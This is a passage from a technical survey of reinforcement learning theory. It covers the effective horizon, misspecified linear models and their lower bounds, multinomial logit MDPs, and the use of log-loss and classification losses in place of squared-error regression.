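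Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, GORP (greedy over random policy). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, finishing the episode with random actions each time, and averages each sequence's returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. This takes H²·Aᵏ·m environment steps, which equals H²·A^(k + log_A m). The *effective horizon* is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP finds the optimal policy with probability at least 1/2.

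In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps of interaction, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The next table compares several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN took. The correlations are rank correlations over the environments that each algorithm solved. The last column is the median factor by which the bound differed from PPO's step count.

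| Bound on the number of steps | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median factor, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H·Aᴴ/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Exploration with bonuses, SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Random play until it has tried every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| Exhaustive search over a short planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 10⁵ |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |
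| Steps taken by the other deep learning algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 |

In deterministic environments, the tabular bound for exploration with bonuses is about the right size but barely distinguishes easy environments from hard ones. The effective horizon ranks the environments by difficulty about as well as one deep learning algorithm's results predict the ranking for the other. A bound for linear MDPs would probably do no better than the tabular one, because in deterministic environments U is 1 and d is at least the number of states.

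The tabular bound also doesn't depend on the rewards, so it can't explain why more frequent rewards make learning easier. Across 77 MiniGrid variants with added rewards, the change in difficulty predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation with the observed change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning-window bound's correlation was lower for PPO (0.20) but higher for DQN (0.70).

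The study's main weakness is that it tested the effective horizon on the same 155 environments in which the property of the random policy was noticed, which may partly explain the high correlations. The effective horizon also does not account for generalization between states, since GORP only memorizes a sequence of actions.

### Stochastic environments

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same environments random by adding "sticky" actions, so that the previous action had a 25% chance of repeating at every step. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return.

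GORP fails here because no fixed sequence of actions works. The new algorithm, SQIRL, collects episodes by random play, uses regression to estimate the random policy's values, and improves them with up to four more Bellman backups. The regression only has to predict accurately on data like its training data, and neural networks do this well, so SQIRL's guarantee covers them. Its sample complexity bound is exponential in a stochastic version of the effective horizon but not in H.

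With five million steps per environment, PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL's number of steps correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's correlated at only 0.48. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

The correlations are evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reasons as SQIRL, but they don't test a bound. They compare SQIRL's actual performance with that of PPO and DQN, and the researchers tuned SQIRL's two main parameters separately for each environment.

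The effective horizon is also hard to estimate in advance. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) estimated it for random tree MDPs with 4 to 122 states. Even for MDPs this small, the estimate required simulation, and the experiment left out stochastic environments as too difficult.

### What worst-case bounds are for

The lower bound in a minimax result comes from environments designed to be hard, such as the two-state problems behind the tabular bound. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar design for discounted and average-reward problems. Theorists do not intend these bounds as forecasts for typical problems. Few games resemble the hard environments, which helps explain why the bounds don't rank Atari games well.

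A minimax upper bound guarantees that the algorithm succeeds on every problem in the class within a certain number of episodes, even if the learner doesn't know which problem it faces. The effective horizon can't replace this guarantee, because it depends on the unknown environment and can be about as long as the episode, as in the combination lock. PPO failed in 60 of the 155 deterministic environments, so cases where random exploration isn't enough are not rare.

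This argument defends the tabular bounds well, because their assumptions hold in any finite MDP. It is less convincing for linear MDPs, where the guarantee covers only problems with exactly linear transitions. When each action leads to few next states, such problems have a small feature dimension d only if they have few states.

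## Approximate models and alternatives to squared-error regression

Hardly any real environment has exactly linear transitions, so the guarantees for linear MDPs are useful only if they still hold approximately when the model is slightly wrong. Jin and colleagues proved that LSVI-UCB has this property. Suppose that at every state-action pair, some linear model comes within ζ of the true reward and within total variation distance ζ of the true next-state distribution. With a wider bonus, the regret is then

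Õ( √(d³H³T) + ζdHT ).

The new term adds a loss of about ζdH² to every episode, and more data do not reduce it. For d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, this loss is 1 out of a possible total reward of 10, ignoring constants. At ζ = 0.01 the loss is 10, so the guarantee is vacuous.

### How regression amplifies a small error

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a bandit example in which the ordinary optimistic algorithm fails. During the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action per round, with features that alternate between (ε, 0) and (0, ε). In the second half, it chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and one with features (0, 0). The true weights are (½, −½), so these actions are worth ½ and 0.

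The rewards have no noise, but the early ones differ from the linear prediction by ε. The learner sees −ε/2 instead of ε/2 on the first axis, and ε/2 instead of −ε/2 on the second. The weights (−½, ½) fit these data perfectly and give the action (2, 1) an estimated value of −½. An error of ε on a feature of length ε changes a coefficient by 1, however small ε is. With ε = 0.01 and 100 million rounds, the bonus for (2, 1) has shrunk to about 0.42 by the halfway point. Adding this to −½ gives a negative score, so the learner picks the worthless action for the remaining 50 million rounds.

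In general, errors Δᵢ in k past observations shift the prediction at a feature vector x by Σ xᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢΔᵢ. If no error exceeds ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this shift by

ε·√k·u(x).

Random noise contributes an error of order u(x), because positive and negative noise terms mostly cancel. Systematic errors may not cancel, which introduces a factor of √k. If a direction receives a share q of the data, u(x) is about 1/√(qk) and the systematic error can reach ε/√q, so it depends on how the data are spread across directions and not on the number of data points.

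The remedy is a bonus that also covers the systematic error. Jin and colleagues add a term of order ζH√(kd) to β. Their bound on the shift is √d times looser than the one above, and using the tighter bound in their proof would reduce the extra regret to ζ√d·HT. Lattimore and colleagues add ε·Σ|xᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| to each score. In the example, this raises the score of (2, 1) by 3, so the learner tries the action and learns its value. The regret for linear bandits becomes Õ(d√T + ε√d·T).

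Both proofs use the uncertainty norm and the elliptical potential lemma as before, but the learner has to know the size of the error in advance. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2020) removes this requirement for contextual bandits.

### Why a loss of ε√d is hard to avoid

A learner that can choose its data freely should spread them over all feature directions, as a G-optimal design does. Lattimore and colleagues use a nearly optimal design with at most 4d·log log d + 16 distinct actions. Least squares on these actions predicts every action's reward to within ε(1 + √(2d)), so the action with the highest prediction is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 627 noiseless observations guarantee a loss of at most about 0.30, regardless of the number of actions.

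For the lower bound, they hide one good action among many whose features are nearly perpendicular. The good action pays δ and all others pay 0. Take the weight vector that points along the good action's features and has length δ. It predicts δ for the good action and almost 0 for the rest, so a linear model fits to within ε. The learner sees only zeros until it happens to try the good action. As in the secret-action tree for linear Q⋆, the number of such actions can grow exponentially with d, so a guaranteed loss below δ can require

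½·exp( (d − 1)ε² / (8δ²) )

observations. This is exponential in d if δ is a fixed multiple of ε, and it is harmless once δ is of order ε√d.

The constants matter at moderate dimensions. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula shows only that 627 observations can't guarantee a loss below about 0.013, so the best achievable guarantee might be anywhere between 0.013 and 0.30. For d = 10,000, guaranteeing a loss of 0.05 takes more than 10²¹ observations.

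Lattimore and colleagues built on a result in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019). The environment is the first section's tree with one rewarding leaf, where each state has two actions and the states' feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. The Q-function of every policy is within δ of a linear function. Even a learner that knows all the transitions needs on the order of min(2^H, exp(dδ²/16)) episodes to get within ½ of the optimal value, which is 1. Random unit vectors work as features, so almost every feature map of the right dimension makes the problem hard.

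This result gives a strong bound only when the error is large or the dimension is very high, although it is sometimes taken to apply to good features in general. With δ = 0.01 and H = 20, the bound reaches 2²⁰ episodes only when d is above 2 million, and it is trivial for d = 100.

Du and colleagues prove the same lower bound for transition probabilities that are each within δ of linear, a much weaker condition than closeness in total variation. If the next state is uniform over 1,000 states, a model that gives every state probability zero is within 0.001 of each true probability, though useless for prediction. Total variation adds up the errors over all next states, so a bound of ζ on it limits the error in the expected value of any function between 0 and H to order ζH, which is the guarantee LSVI-UCB needs.

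Errors also accumulate over steps. In discounted problems with a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues find a policy whose value is about ε√d/(1−γ)² below optimal if every Q^π is within ε of linear. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that gap is 10, the largest value any policy can have. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) reduces the gap to about ε√d/(1−γ), or 1 in this example. Its algorithm changes the action in a state only if the estimated gain exceeds the possible estimation error. Weisz and colleagues also prove that any planner that guarantees a much smaller gap needs exponentially many simulator calls.

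### When a learner can avoid the amplification

The √d arises when the data cover every feature direction but not every action. With stronger coverage, a different kind of regression avoids it. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) considers a learner that trains on one distribution and has to predict well on another, under which no point is more than C times as likely as in training. The learner has a finite class of candidate functions, one of which is within ε of the true function everywhere.

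Least squares may select a different candidate. Let C = 100 and ε = 0.01. Candidate f is off by 0.01 everywhere. Candidate g is exact on 99% of the training data and off by 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Both have a training mean squared error of 0.0001, so a tiny change can make least squares select g. If the test distribution concentrates on that 1%, the error of g is 0.1, or ε√C.

The paper's disagreement-based regression compares two candidates only at data points where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. Here f and g differ by 0.01 on most of the data, so the method ignores those points. On the remaining 1% they differ by 0.09, and f fits better there. The method picks the candidate that does best against its strongest rival in these comparisons. The chosen candidate's root mean squared error on the test distribution is at most √17·ε, about 0.04 here, plus a term that goes to zero as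 the amount of data grows. The √17·ε term does not grow with C.

Amortila and colleagues then use this method in place of least squares in reinforcement learning. In the offline setting, the loss due to model error falls from order ε√C/(1−γ) to order ε/(1−γ) if the dataset covers the state-action pairs that the candidates' greedy policies visit. Online, they get a similar result for the GOLF algorithm when the MDP has a small coverability constant C, which means that a single distribution covers what every policy visits, up to a factor of C.

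These results are consistent with the lower bounds. If there is one good action among k others, C is k, and the method needs on the order of k samples, enough to try every action. The proof uses density ratios and a union bound over candidates, with no uncertainty norm or elliptical potential. The method doesn't appear to be computationally tractable, because its objective is neither smooth nor convex.

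Amplification can also disappear if the model is most accurate where it matters. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies errors that are at most ρ times the gap between an action and the best one. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) relates this condition to learning from data that an adversary has corrupted, in MDPs as well as bandits. The idea is simple. Suppose an algorithm has regret a√T + bC when the total corruption is C. Treat the model errors as corruption. Their total is at most ρ times the regret, so

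Regret ≤ a√T + bρ·Regret,

and if bρ is at most ½, the regret is at most 2a√T. The term that grows in proportion to T is gone.

### Softmax transitions

A linear model constrains its features even when it fits exactly, because φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′) must be a probability for every state, action and next state. The probabilities over next states sum to 1, so all feature vectors must lie in one hyperplane, and doubling the features of a single state-action pair would make its probabilities sum to 2. Each probability must also be nonnegative. For example, if a swimmer's chance of moving right is modeled as 0.6 − 0.2x, where x is the strength of the current, the model works for x = 2 but gives a probability of −0.2 for x = 4.

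The multinomial logit (MNL) MDP, which Hwang and Oh proposed in 2023, avoids the problem with a softmax:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = exp( φ(s′|s,a)ᵀθₕ ) / Σ exp( φ(s″|s,a)ᵀθₕ ), summed over the reachable next states s″.

As in a linear mixture MDP, the features depend on the next state and the unknown is a vector of d weights per step. Any features and weights give a valid distribution. In the river, if "one state to the right" has feature 1 and "stay" has feature 0, a success probability of 0.35 corresponds to θ = log(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.62. The learner must know which next states are reachable, and the model gives each of them a positive probability. If a wall might or might not block a move, the model can therefore only approximate either case, using very large weights.

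The learner fits θ by maximum likelihood, minimizing the sum of −log Pθ(s′) over the observed transitions, which has no closed-form solution. The curvature of this loss plays the role of the Gram matrix in ridge regression. With two possible next states, each observation adds p(1−p)·xxᵀ to the curvature, where p is the probability of one of them and x is the difference between their features, so a transition whose outcome was nearly certain adds little information about θ.

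The earliest analysis accounted for the worst case, where the loss is as flat as possible. The constant κ is defined so that, for every weight vector of length at most B, the product of the probabilities of any two reachable next states is at least 1/κ. It grows like e^B, so with two next states whose features differ by 1, κ is about 150 for B = 5 and 22,000 for B = 10.

This is too pessimistic, because the expected next value is also insensitive to θ when the outcome is nearly certain. If the two next states have values V₁ and V₀, the derivative of the expected value is p(1−p)(V₁−V₀)x. Dividing the magnitude of the coefficient of x by the square root of the curvature gives √(p(1−p))·|V₁−V₀|, the standard deviation of the next state's value. The relevant error therefore depends on this standard deviation and not on κ.

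Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi (2026) turn this effect into a regret bound in *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs*. Let σ̄² be the variance of V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) under the optimal action, divided by H² and averaged over the states the learner visits. Then σ̄ is at most ½. The table gives regret bounds, omitting logarithms and a factor of B, and their values for d = H = 10, K = 1,000,000 and κ = 150.

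| Result | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Oh (2023) | κdH²√K | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | dH²√K | 10⁶ |
| Boudart and colleagues (2026) | σ̄dH²√K | 3 × 10⁵ if σ̄ = 1/√H |
| Lower bound, Park and colleagues (2024) | d√(H³K) | 3 × 10⁵ |

The trivial bound HK is 10⁷, so the oldest result guarantees nothing here. Boudart and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order σ̄dH²√K. The hard problem in their proof has σ̄ of order 1/√H, where both bounds are of order d√(H³K), the optimal rate for linear mixtures. This leaves open whether regret of order dH²√K is unavoidable on some problems with σ̄ close to ½. The law of total variance would keep σ̄ below about 1/(2√H) if the visited states came from the optimal policy, but the states the learner visits can have higher variance.

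The LIVAROT algorithm begins with an exploration phase that shrinks the confidence set until the curvature varies by at most a constant factor within it. After this phase, the elliptical norm and the potential argument still apply, with the curvature matrix in place of the Gram matrix. There is no closed form as in ridge regression, so the algorithm updates θ in steps, using quadratic approximations of the loss.

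The exploration phase is the weak point of the theorem. In the proof, its length contains κ⁸d⁶ and exceeds 10³⁰ for d = 10, B = 5 and κ = 150. According to Boudart and colleagues, much shorter phases are enough in practice.

### Log-loss and small costs

Squared error penalizes a prediction error of 0.02 equally whatever the true mean. But an outcome that is 0 or 1 with mean p has variance p(1−p), so the same number of observations gives a much more precise estimate of p when p is near 0 than when p is near ½.

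This is easiest to see with costs instead of rewards. Suppose that in some state the cost is always 0, and the learner compares a candidate that predicts 0 there with one that predicts 0.02. After 200 observations, their squared errors differ by 200 × 0.0004 = 0.08, and noise in other states can easily outweigh this difference. But under the second candidate, the probability of 200 zeros in a row is only 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, which is strong evidence against it.

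Log-loss uses this evidence. For a prediction f and an outcome y between 0 and 1, it is

−y·log f − (1−y)·log(1−f).

On average the mean of y minimizes it, even if y is not binary. For N candidates and n observations, least squares guarantees that Σ(f̂ − f⋆)² is of order log N, where f̂ is the fitted candidate and f⋆ the true one. For log-loss the corresponding guarantee is

Σ (f̂ − f⋆)²/(f̂ + f⋆) of order log N,

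which demands more accuracy where the mean is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total absolute error is then about √(L·log N), where L is the sum of f̂ + f⋆, instead of √(n·log N). With n = 10,000, log N = 10 and an average cost of 0.01, L is about 200. The error bound falls from 316 to 45.

*Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2021) applies this idea to contextual bandits. With A actions, its algorithm's regret is of order √(A·L⋆·log N) + A·log N, where L⋆ is the total cost of the best policy. Such bounds are called first-order or small-cost bounds. If the best policy has zero cost, the regret doesn't grow with √T.

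Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, replaced squared error with log-loss in fitted Q-iteration, an offline method that repeatedly regresses on estimated Bellman backups. The number of samples the log-loss version needs scales with the cost of the optimal policy, which is zero if that policy always reaches the goal without incurring any cost. In their experiments, the log-loss version also needed fewer samples than the squared-error version on problems where the optimal policy reliably reaches the goal.

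Log-loss is closely linked to weighted ridge regression. If f = φᵀw, each observation adds on average φφᵀ/(f(1−f)) to the curvature of the log-loss at the true weights. It would add the same term to the Gram matrix of a regression that weights each observation by the inverse variance of a coin flip with mean f. Log-loss therefore does a form of variance weighting without a separate estimate of the variance. The weights are too cautious when outcomes are not binary. For example, a cost that is always ½ has no variance, but log-loss weights it like a fair coin flip.

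Distributional methods fit the whole distribution of the total cost by maximum likelihood. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, show that log-loss gives first-order bounds and that distributional methods give second-order bounds, which scale with the variance of the policy's total cost. When the total cost is between 0 and 1, its variance never exceeds its mean, so a second-order bound is at least as good as a first-order one, apart from lower-order terms. Distributional methods need a stronger assumption, because the class of candidate distributions has to be closed under a Bellman backup of entire distributions.

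Fewer of the linear tools carry over to log-loss. With linear predictions, the loss is convex in w, so fitting is easy, but φᵀw must stay between 0 and 1 and the minimizer has no closed form. A likelihood argument over the candidates replaces the self-normalized bound. Potential arguments still limit how often the learner's predictions can be badly wrong, usually through an eluder-type dimension. The online algorithms use global optimism, so they can't plan efficiently by backward induction.

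### Classification in deep reinforcement learning

Deep learning researchers have also moved away from squared error, for practical reasons. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divide the range of values into bins and train the network to output a probability for each bin. They spread each single-number target over neighboring bins with a Gaussian and train with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The predicted value is the average of the bin centers, weighted by their probabilities.

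Cross-entropy improved results on Atari games, robotic manipulation, chess without search and a language task based on Wordle, and the gains held up for large networks, which are hard to train with squared error. It also did better on Atari than C51, an older algorithm that models the full distribution of returns, which suggests that modeling the distribution is not the main reason for the gain. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that change during training. The small-cost theorems don't directly cover either effect.

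Later results are more mixed. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Function Estimation with Classification Plug-and-Play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that switching to classification helped some offline algorithms on some tasks but made others dramatically worse. Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, combined cross-entropy with large, regularized value networks and trained single agents on many tasks at once. They got good results on benchmarks including humanoid control. TD-MPC2, one of the stronger methods in the control experiments described earlier, also learns its values by classification over bins.
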